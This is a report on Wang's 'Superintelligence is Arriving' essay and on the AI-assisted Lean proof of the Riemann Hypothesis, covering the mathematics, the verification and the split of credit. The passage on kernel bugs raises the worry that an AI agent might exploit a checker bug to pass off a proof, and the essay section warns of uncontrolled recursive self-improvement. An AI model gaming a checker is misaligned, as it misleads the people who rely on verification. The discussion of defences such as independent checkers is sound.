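# Alexandr Wang's claim that the Riemann Hypothesis proof marks the arrival of superintelligence

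## What Wang wrote about the Riemann Hypothesis

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on 22 November 2026. Its main evidence is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and had announced it two days before Wang's post. Wang inferred from the proof that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans, is close, and he warned that people may not be able to control it.

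The proof is correct, but how much follows from it is an open question. Wang said that a great deal does, although a theorem about prime numbers has no obvious bearing on medicine, engineering, or whether AI models can build better AI models.

Wang was 29 when he wrote the essay. He co-founded the AI data company Scale AI in 2016 and moved to Meta in 2025, after Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026). He is Meta's first chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI research group.

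Alpöge made his announcement on a Friday. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. On Saturday a group of independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it. So by Sunday Wang was commenting on a checked result, although Newsweek's story on his essay, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), still described the work as unchecked on Monday.

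Wang did not say who wrote the proof, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He was plainly writing about a proof that an AI had helped to find, which rules out the other candidate that weekend, a manuscript that the Stanford researcher Alessandro Maria Masullo had produced without AI.

### The passage on the proof

Press reports quote only excerpts of the essay, and these do not always match, so some of the wording attributed to Wang is more reliable than the rest.

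Wang began by saying it was "hard to overstate the magnitude of discovery that we have just witnessed", according to Fortune's report, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He went on to say that for most people who have studied mathematics, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment", and nothing else humanity has done compares with it for "sheer intellectual might". More than one outlet quotes each of the last two phrases. The ranking is Wang's own, though he presents it as the common view of people with mathematical training.

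Wang then writes that the proof was completed "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand". He is making two claims. The first is that the AI deserves some credit, though "help" is a modest word that could describe the contribution of a collaborator or a good calculator. The second is that nobody can explain how the model arrives at what it produces. Wang seems to have cared more about the second, which he later gives as a reason for fear. The press accounts quote nothing from him on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

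The most widely repeated line compares the proof with the atomic bomb. In Lichtenberg's version, Wang wrote that building a bomb is "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". In Faisal's version, Wang said that physicists would call it one, so he was reporting (or guessing at) the view of the profession that built the bomb rather than giving his own.

In the press accounts, Wang brought up one benchmark, the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or scoring, which developers use to compare AI systems. Kanchwala reports that Wang dated the present shift to December 2024, when models began acing the AIME, that he now considers coding nearly solved, and that he pointed to strong abilities in cybersecurity and in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task by itself. The News International's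 *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) paraphrases his conclusion that once models could do AIME problems, their raw reasoning exceeded what most coding, engineering and business work requires day to day. These remarks go from one contest that models have outgrown to the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem that no contest would set. They don't amount to a general claim that benchmarks have reached saturation, the point at which the best systems all score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them.

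Most of Wang's case depends on his claim about what still holds AI back. According to Lichtenberg, Wang wrote that AI no longer lacks intelligence, and that what it still needs is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By "plumbing" he appears to mean giving a model access to data and tools, and some way of finding out whether an attempt succeeded. The News International paraphrases him as citing physical experiments, data and feedback loops, and as saying that once AI gets past these bottlenecks it will surpass the top human experts in almost every domain.

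Wang applied this first to his own field, AI research. He wrote that most researchers would agree it is "certainly much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". He concluded that models will have enough intelligence to "automate all of AI research", and that they will be "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves. This process, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, is usually called recursive self-improvement. He also expected the models to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

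### Arriving or arrived

Wang wrote, in both the title and the text, that superintelligence "is arriving", not that it is already here. The surrounding sentences are also about the future: models are "going to be" intelligent enough, and what people do "over the next year" will shape the world they end up in. Reporters mostly preserved this distinction. Giella described superintelligence as arriving soon, and the Anadolu news agency's story, published in The Express Tribune as *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), placed it slightly further in the future. Sola (2026), in the French commentary *« La superintelligence arrive »*, reads the whole essay as a projection of an AI that would gradually overtake the best specialists in a wide range of tasks.

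Wang does make one strong claim in the present tense. Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, quotes him as saying that "the scientific and technical problems on capability progress are likely solved". Together with the remark about plumbing, this makes his position fairly clear. He thinks the scientific part is probably finished, and what remains is connecting the models to the world and letting them run.

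It is less clear what role he gave the proof. The News International quotes him as seeing it "as clearly marking the beginning of a significant change", while Kanchwala paraphrases him as calling it the clearest sign of a significant change. The first version dates the start of the change to November 2026, while the second implies that it was already under way. Kanchwala's reading fits better with the rest of the essay, since Wang traced the shift back to December 2024. The News International's quotations also call for caution. It presents as Wang's own opinion the statement that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is to build it safely, but Lichtenberg and Kanchwala both show that he mentioned this view to attack it.

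It is fair to say that Wang sees the proof as marking the arrival of superintelligence, if "arrival" means a process that has become visible but is not yet complete.

### The argument as a set of premises

Wang did not set out his reasoning in steps. What follows is a reconstruction, which supplies some links that he left unstated:

1. The AI did decisive work on the proof.
2. Solving this problem shows ability above that of any human.
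3. Now that benchmarks are saturated, a problem of this kind is a better gauge of what AI can do.
4. The ability carries over to other fields, and above all to AI research.

Therefore superintelligence is arriving.

Wang gives little support for the premise that the AI did the decisive work, writing only that the alien mind "helped". He still needs that premise to claim superintelligence, because if Alpöge had supplied the ideas and Claude had written them out in Lean, the proof would be evidence of what Alpöge can do with a very good assistant.

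The premise that the system's ability exceeds any human's rests on the "pinnacle" passage and on the undisputed fact that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for most of 167 years. That failure shows only that no human had proved it by 2026, not that no human could. Wang slips from the first claim to the second. How much this matters depends partly on the definition of superintelligence. Some definitions require a system to beat the best people at nearly everything, while others require only a large enough lead in some fields.

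The premise about benchmarks is the one least based on what Wang wrote, but the argument has a gap without it. A sceptic can ask why solving one problem once should outweigh the thousands of scored tasks that developers usually use to judge their models. The natural reply is that those tasks are no longer informative. Wang's remark about the AIME suggests this reply, which he seems to have thought too obvious to spell out.

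Wang's argument depends mostly on the claim that the ability to prove the Riemann Hypothesis carries over to other tasks. He places the Riemann Hypothesis at the top of a scale of intellectual difficulty and AI research well below it, and reasons that a system that can do the harder thing can do the easier one. Sola objects that human activities don't all fall on a single scale. A machine can check a formal proof, whereas a health policy has to account for bodies, institutions and people's values, so a system could be superb at proofs and mediocre at health policy.

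Wang half concedes this. He grants that AI does not yet have what he calls know-how, plumbing and experimentation, meaning whatever a field demands besides reasoning. The disagreement is about how much that includes. If it is plumbing in the ordinary sense, tedious work that competent people finish in a year or two, his conclusion follows quickly. But if experiments in biology take as long as cells take to grow, and training a new model takes chips, energy and money that no amount of reasoning can supply (Sola makes this point about recursive self-improvement in particular), then "arriving" could take a very long time. In the essay, as reported, Wang insists that the coming year matters but does not estimate how long the remaining obstacles will take to clear.

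Someone who rejects the ranking can still accept everything before it and conclude that the AI is superhuman at proving theorems. That conclusion would have been astonishing a few years ago, but it is much less than Wang wanted to show.

### The warning and the "handover"

The second half of Wang's message moves from the "alien mind" to the problem of control. Mathematicians have not yet digested the proof, he wrote, and nearly every field could similarly start to move faster than people can understand or monitor. Nash (2026), in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer Sends Disturbing Warning*, quotes the central passage, in which Wang finds it equally hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He accused his own industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence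 as inevitable and safety as the only thing left to work out, and wrote: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." "Handover" was a current word in the industry that month. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had described meeting people in San Francisco who regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned of a "gradual handover" a few days before Wang did. Wang thought that a future with more human agency was possible if the whole industry left what he called the "default path". Kanchwala points out that he did not say whether Meta is on that path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains more harshly that AI companies and their leaders in general disown the idea of a handover because they know people hate it, but have no better plan.

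### The response

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to The Next Web, and people on both the left and the right expressed alarm. Jon Favreau, who directed speechwriting in Barack Obama's White House, called it "madness", with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the leading laboratories. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed earlier warnings from inside the industry and asked how many more it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction".

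Members of Congress used the essay within hours. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She is an original co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September. According to Faisal, the bill would freeze the training and release of models built with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department has staff and has written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Faisal also reports that Senator Cory Booker, on the day the essay appeared, urged Congress to curb the "race to recursive self-improvement". Favreau, Kelly and Ansari all accepted Wang's forecast and discussed how to respond to it. None of them examined the step from a theorem to superintelligence, where the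 argument is most open to attack.

Wang replied to Favreau, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," and added that leadership now mattered more than ever. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse models by months as evidence of the company's good faith. Faisal attributes the delay to safety concerns. Wang also cited a call from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all laboratories to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement.

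### What Wang's position does to his testimony

Wang runs a laboratory at Meta with "superintelligence" in its name. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure, and that Zuckerberg told investors in January to expect a big year for "delivering personal superintelligence". An executive in Wang's position has an obvious reason to believe that superintelligence is within reach, and to want others to believe it.

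The proof itself, though, is a competitor's result, which would ordinarily give Wang a commercial reason to criticize it or say nothing. He instead ranked it above every other human intellectual achievement. That praise deserves more credit than the same words would from Anthropic, but it conceded less to a competitor than it could have, because he left out the authors' names and made his forecast about "the models" in general, which include Meta's own.

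The warning also fit poorly with Meta's public position. In August Zuckerberg had complained that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom", and he had rejected a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a global slowdown. Faisal describes the essay as the first time the head of Meta's superintelligence effort had said in public that humanity may not stay in control. Wang's follow-up moved him back towards Zuckerberg, since a rule that computing power should go mainly to customers would suit Meta's enormous consumer business.

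Wang worked at another company and had no inside view of how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, so he could judge the AI's share of the work only from the public record. He does know AI research at first hand, and his opinion of how hard it is counts for something. But his key sentence compares AI research with the Riemann Hypothesis, and he supported that comparison only by saying that most researchers would agree.

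## What the Riemann Hypothesis says and how its proof was checked

The Riemann Hypothesis, whose proof Wang ranked above every other intellectual achievement, is a narrow statement about prime numbers. These are the whole numbers greater than 1, such as 7 or 13, that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, at an average rate mathematicians have known since 1896. They scatter irregularly around that average, and the hypothesis limits how far they can deviate from it.

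### The zeta function and its zeros

Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of a function that seems at first to have nothing to do with primes. Take a number s greater than 1, raise every whole number to the power s, and add up the reciprocals:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This is the zeta function. At s = 2 the total is π²/6, about 1.645, as Leonhard Euler found in 1734. Euler also discovered that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value:

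ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …

The factor for 2 expands into 1 + 1/2^s + 1/4^s + 1/8^s and so on, and the factor for 3 into 1 + 1/3^s + 1/9^s and so on. Multiplying the two gives one term for every number built only from 2s and 3s. Multiplying the factors for all the primes gives exactly one term for every whole number, because each whole number breaks down into primes in exactly one way. Facts about ζ are therefore also facts about the primes.

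Riemann let s be a complex number. Such a number has two coordinates, like a location on a map. Its real part measures how far across it lies, and its imaginary part measures how far up. The sum settles on a value only where the real part exceeds 1, but the function can be extended smoothly beyond that region in exactly one way. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, compares this to the way a short arc determines the rest of its circle. The extended function has a value everywhere except at s = 1, where it goes to infinity.

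A zero of the zeta function is a point where the function equals 0. There are zeros at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number, which mathematicians call trivial because their positions follow directly from a formula. All the other zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The three lowest above the horizontal axis have real part exactly 1/2 and imaginary parts of about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01, and each has a mirror image below the axis. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros before 2026, but there are infinitely many, so checking individual zeros could not prove the hypothesis.

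### From the zeros to the primes

Riemann's 1859 paper connected the primes to the zeros through an exact formula. The University of Minnesota lecture notes *Riemann and zeta* sketch how he got there from Euler's product. The version that is easiest to write down counts primes by weight: each prime p, and each power of p, adds log p (the natural logarithm) to a running total. If ψ(x) is the total up to x, then

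ψ(x) = x − (the sum of x^ρ/ρ over all non-trivial zeros ρ) − (a correction smaller than 2)

The first term, x, is the average trend, and every zero adds an error to it. The zero's real part, β, sets the size of the error, which is x^β divided by the zero's distance from the origin. Its imaginary part, γ, makes the error alternate between positive and negative as x grows. According to Abakcus's summary, a Quanta Magazine video compares each zero to a harmonic in a musical note.

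If β is 1/2, then x^β is the square root of x, so a zero on the line adds an error of about that size, before the division just mentioned. In the ordinary count of primes, where every prime counts as 1, the error is smaller by a further factor of about log x. A zero with real part 3/4 would add a much larger error. At x = 10^24, the square root is a trillion and x^(3/4) is a million times larger, and the ratio keeps growing with x. The value 1/2 is the best possible, because zeros come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so a zero to the left of the line would bring another one to the right.

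Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime, or about one in 14 near a million. Integrating 1/log t from 0 to x gives the logarithmic integral, the usual prediction for the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000, it predicts about 78,628 primes. The actual number is 78,498, so the prediction is too high by about 130, an error of less than 0.2 percent.

Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, this gap must be smaller than √x × log x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At a million, √x is 1,000, log x is about 13.8 and 8π is about 25.1, so the limit is about 550, well above the actual gap of 130. Only about 30 of the 130 comes from the non-trivial zeros, and the lowest pair accounts for at most about ten. The remaining 100 or so comes from squares and higher powers of primes, which are included in Riemann's formula but not in the plain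 count.

Anyone can check the figures for a million by counting, so they are no evidence for the hypothesis. The proof guarantees that the gap stays under Schoenfeld's limit at every larger number, including those too large for any computer to count to.

Alpöge and Claude also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 7. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" often refers to much broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover. Maier adds that thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Those that relied only on the versions now proved are theorems without further work.

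### The idea of the proof

Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the Riemann Hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found an elementary method of proving it. According to Alpöge's four-page announcement, the new argument descends from Stepanov's. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

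In the function-field setting, the problem is to count the solutions of an equation in two unknowns over a finite number system with q elements. The expected number is about q, and the hypothesis amounts to an error of at most about √q. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. For example, (t − 3)^5 has a zero of multiplicity 5 at t = 3, meaning that the polynomial and its first four derivatives are all zero there. The number of zeros, counted with multiplicity, cannot exceed the polynomial's degree. So if a polynomial of degree D is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then m × N is at most D, and therefore N is at most D/m. Taking m to be about √q, and D only slightly more than q × √q, gives an upper limit of q plus a modest multiple of √q. A further argument uses this upper limit to get a lower one.

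The method has no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes because multiplicity depends on derivatives. A polynomial has a derivative, but a whole number such as 12 is a constant, so its derivative in the usual sense is 0. Alpöge writes that finding multiplicity over the integers would be "something like differentiating whole numbers".

The proof gets around this with theta lifts. Number theorists study automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that encode arithmetic information. A theta lift turns an automorphic form on one group of symmetries into an automorphic form on another. The proof chains many of these lifts together, and each lift serves as the counterpart of one unit of multiplicity. For a weighted sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so it would have about a thousand for X = 1,000,000 and grows without limit as X grows. Claude suggested this length.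 It astonished Alpöge, who adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" The length matches the multiplicity of about √q in Stepanov's argument.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean files, traces the route from these lifts to the theorem. The chain of lifts, together with other advanced tools from number theory, gives an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. The sums can exceed their expected value by only slightly more than √x. The bound is one-sided, and it only needs to hold on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large values of Y.

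That is enough to prove the hypothesis, because the oscillating error from any zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push one of the sums over the bound inside such a stretch. So there are no zeros to the right of the line. Zeros come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so there are none to the left of it in the strip either. Two independent checkers confirmed this last part of the argument separately, taking the bound as an assumption. Nearly all the difficulty and new mathematics are in proving the bound.

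A specialist would want much more detail than this, but Alpöge's note describes the mathematics only in fragments, as Maier observes. Its hints about the middle of the proof are too brief for a reader to reconstruct the argument. The complete argument exists only as Lean code.

### What a Lean check establishes

Proofs in journals leave out steps that an expert can fill in, and referees sometimes miss errors in those steps. A formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In principle a person could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that computers do it instead. Earlier examples of formal proofs include those of the four-colour theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres,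 which Hales himself proved.

Lean, which dates from 2013, has a small core program called the kernel. Compiling a Lean file converts each proof into a long series of elementary deductions. The kernel checks each deduction against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the file.

The proof could still be wrong in a few ways. It might rely on an assumption that nobody has justified, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: logically equivalent statements count as equal, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one can treat equivalent objects as identical. Lean programmers can mark an unfinished step with the placeholder "sorry", but it then appears in the list.

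The kernel itself might also have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Some users began to worry that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. The standard precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, since the checkers are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner had also just created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem.

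No program can establish that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives an example. A two-line Lean definition named "FermatsLastTheorem" states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean compiles it without an error, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^n + 0^n = 0^n. A person who knows Lean has to notice this.

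For some theorems, just reading the formal statement takes a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, the large, expert-checked library of mathematics that Lean users maintain. An AI system formalized the classification of finite simple groups in October, and the meaning of that result depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

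The Riemann Hypothesis is a much easier case. Mathlib already contained its definition, which is a single formula: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then s has real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work behind this definition more than a year before there was a proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude helped choose the wording.

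The clause that excludes s = 1 shows what a reader can catch this way. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which goes through the statement clause by clause, recounts that Loeffler's first version lacked the clause and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the risk. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false only because of that arbitrary choice. The value is about −0.977, so the clause changes nothing, and Lean can prove that the versions with and without it are equivalent. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release and had not had the same scrutiny beforehand, but they add only a few lines, so a reader can find out what the 17 million lines prove by reading about twenty.

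### The checks on the Riemann proof

Alpöge's archive contains 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began publishing verification results on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled without errors, that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepted each file when he ran it again. A second checker, nanoda, written by a different programmer in another language, accepted the whole exported proof in 28 minutes, while con-leche took just over three minutes.

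In Sutherland's runs, five files exceeded the default step limit of one checker, lean4lean, and passed when he raised it. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, could not process one type of definition in the proof and stopped without a result. None of the checkers found an invalid step.

Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on separate machines and got the same results by 21 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) and found no errors.

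Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to check the work of another Anthropic product, but the checkers they ran are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever starts them. Both mathematicians published their files or scripts, and dozens of other people compiled the archive and obtained an identical export. Anyone with a sufficiently large computer can repeat the con-leche run in a few minutes. Maier quotes Sutherland telling Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

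On Saturday 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. They applied four criteria from Buzzard's post of 12 November: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Buzzard published these criteria eight days before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the result. To check that the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that this statement matched Alpöge's theorem exactly. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof that malicious code in the original files could not affect.

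On the morning of 22 November, Maier listed Lean's own kernels as still checking the single exported file, although the kernel had already accepted the files one at a time. Buzzard was waiting for the official comparison tool to finish.

A much shorter proof soon made those delays less important. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines and another of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein's check of the shorter version finished the next day, and this time the comparison tool and both of Lean's own kernels completed their runs.

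| | Original, 20 November | Compact edition, 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | about 17 million | about 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Axioms used | Lean's three | Lean's three |
| Other checkers that accepted it | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron |

The theorem statements in the two versions are identical, but they rely on different releases of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's caution that nobody had formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent. This hardly matters for the correctness of either proof, since each passed its checks against its own copy of Mathlib.

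The proof was certified a day before Wang posted his essay, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported it on the Sunday he posted. Like Newsweek, TechSpot lagged behind. Its *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) still had "may" in the headline on Monday 23 November. Wang was not jumping to conclusions about the mathematics, though readers who met his argument through that coverage could reasonably have thought so. Critics of the essay therefore need an objection other than that the proof was unconfirmed.

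### A correct proof that nobody can yet explain

People can use a theorem without understanding why it is true. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's files with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of the divisors of whole numbers. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can apply elsewhere, and Alpöge's release gave them very little to read. Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

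Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and he plans a proper write-up. He and Claude had produced a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said that the length surprised him more than the claim did.

The files are hard to sort even roughly by area of mathematics. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive diagram of the archive, uses a classifier to predict which area each file belongs to. Its predictions match a language model's classifications of the same files only about half the time.

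Rubinstein's guide is the most detailed public attempt at a readable account. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He wrote it with the help of the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini, and he aims for the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates for Dirichlet characters. Rubinstein proves the estimates, for suitably chosen primes, from results already in the literature.

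The guide does not prove the main inequality. It reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright, and identifies what it takes from the Lean files instead of proving. A reader can therefore follow the last part of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose but has to trust the computer for the core. The guide also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which gives specialists somewhere to start. Rubinstein still calls it a work in progress.

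Others are working on the same problem. *The Riemann Handbook*, by tamnd on GitHub, presents the Lean proof written out as mathematics. The number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, which hundreds of mathematicians attended, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, probably at once. Sernau's version came only five days later and is more than 200 times shorter, which supports the prediction as far as length is concerned. But it is still 76,000 lines of Lean code, and a shorter formal proof is not necessarily easier to explain.

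Wang's remarks about the "alien mind" and the undigested proof are both fair, but they describe different problems. Anyone can trace any line of the proof back to the axioms, so digesting it is a matter of long and difficult work. There is no comparable way to trace how Claude came up with the ideas, so mathematicians may come to understand the proof completely and still know nothing about how the model found it.

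Wang was arguing about what AI can do, so a correct proof is enough for his purposes, whether or not anyone can follow it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, responded to Alpöge's announcement on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) reports that the institute called the news a moment of enormous historical importance but also asked for rigorous human understanding. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it, so the institute is withholding the prize money for now.

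## How much of the proof was Claude's work

Wang's argument assumes that an AI did decisive work on the proof. People who agree that the proof is correct describe that work differently. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes Alpöge as solving the problem "with the help of" an AI tool. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson writes that Alpöge had "gotten Anthropic models to" prove it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede call it "an AI proof" in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Slashdot quotes the Lean community congratulating Alpöge on "Alpöge's proof", and Rubinstein calls it the Alpöge/Claude proof.

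Almost all the evidence about who did what comes from the four-page note that Alpöge posted with his files. He has a stake in the answer because he could be credited with the proof himself and he works for the company that makes Claude. Claude also drafted the note's timeline, after what Alpöge calls a thorough search. The Lean files contain every step of the proof but don't record who thought of each one.

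### Alpöge's account

Alpöge had been preparing for the Riemann Hypothesis since he was a student. He writes that he expected to attempt it decades later, and that in the meantime he tried to learn every tool that might matter. According to *the tool is not the author*, a blog post about one of his earlier results, he earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2020 under the Fields Medalist Manjul Bhargava.

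His timeline covers just under six weeks. As Mowshowitz notes, it opens on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant", which came from OpenAI. OpenAI's release that day consisted of manuscripts by an unreleased model, so the timeline begins with the work of a competitor's AI. Alpöge says he immediately recognized OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, so that each zero counts only once.

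The entry for 9 October is about derivatives on elliptic curves (curves defined by certain cubic equations) that have extra symmetries. He and Claude were presumably looking for a substitute for derivatives, which whole numbers lack.

On 19 October they obtained a short identity that gave a new proof of the function-field version of the hypothesis. André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved that version using advanced theory, whereas the new argument mostly tracks the signs of its terms. This seems to be what Alpöge calls the "toy setting", a simpler problem for trying out ideas. He says that once he had this proof, he knew the real problem would be solved "given enough all-nighters and physical toll". On 20 October they settled on the quantity to bound, a weighted count of primes and their powers.

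The next advance was a determinant built directly from automorphic forms, which Alpöge had been searching for by analogy with function fields. This determinant gave them multiplicity two, and each further theta lift would increase the multiplicity. From then on, he writes, "we were going to win", but he has little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger symmetry groups that the argument needed. Claude had that mastery, and it also suggested how long the chain of lifts should be. The timeline ends on 16 November with the generalized result.

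Alpöge says he set the direction. By his account, he had the two of them combining two quite different ideas from the toy setting, and he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". He says Claude began to leave him in awe only after that. The much-quoted remark that Claude "far outpaced me" ends with the words "near the finish line", so it describes only the last stretch of the project.

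Alpöge also says how far to trust his account. Where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing an AI-written summary that he warns "might make zero sense". Other parts began as his own vague intuition and worked out because of Claude's technical skill, and he finds those less familiar now. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, reads the note as "a paean to Claude" in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), so Alpöge's talk of the model dancing and sparkling deserves less weight. His admission that he couldn't have handled the automorphic forms himself deserves more, since few mathematicians would volunteer that about their most famous result.

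### Would people have found it without Claude?

Alpöge wouldn't have proved the hypothesis without Claude, at least not in 2026. The core of the proof lies in a part of number theory that he says he hasn't mastered, and he had planned for the work to take decades. He could have learned the subject or recruited a specialist, but either would have taken longer than six weeks. No one could have typed the Lean files in that time either, although the compact edition suggests that much of their length was unnecessary.

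It is harder to say whether mathematicians would eventually have found a proof themselves, though one of them may be close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, released a draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI". He wrote that his colleague Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had studied the argument for months and that it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing it, but Alpöge's news changed their minds.

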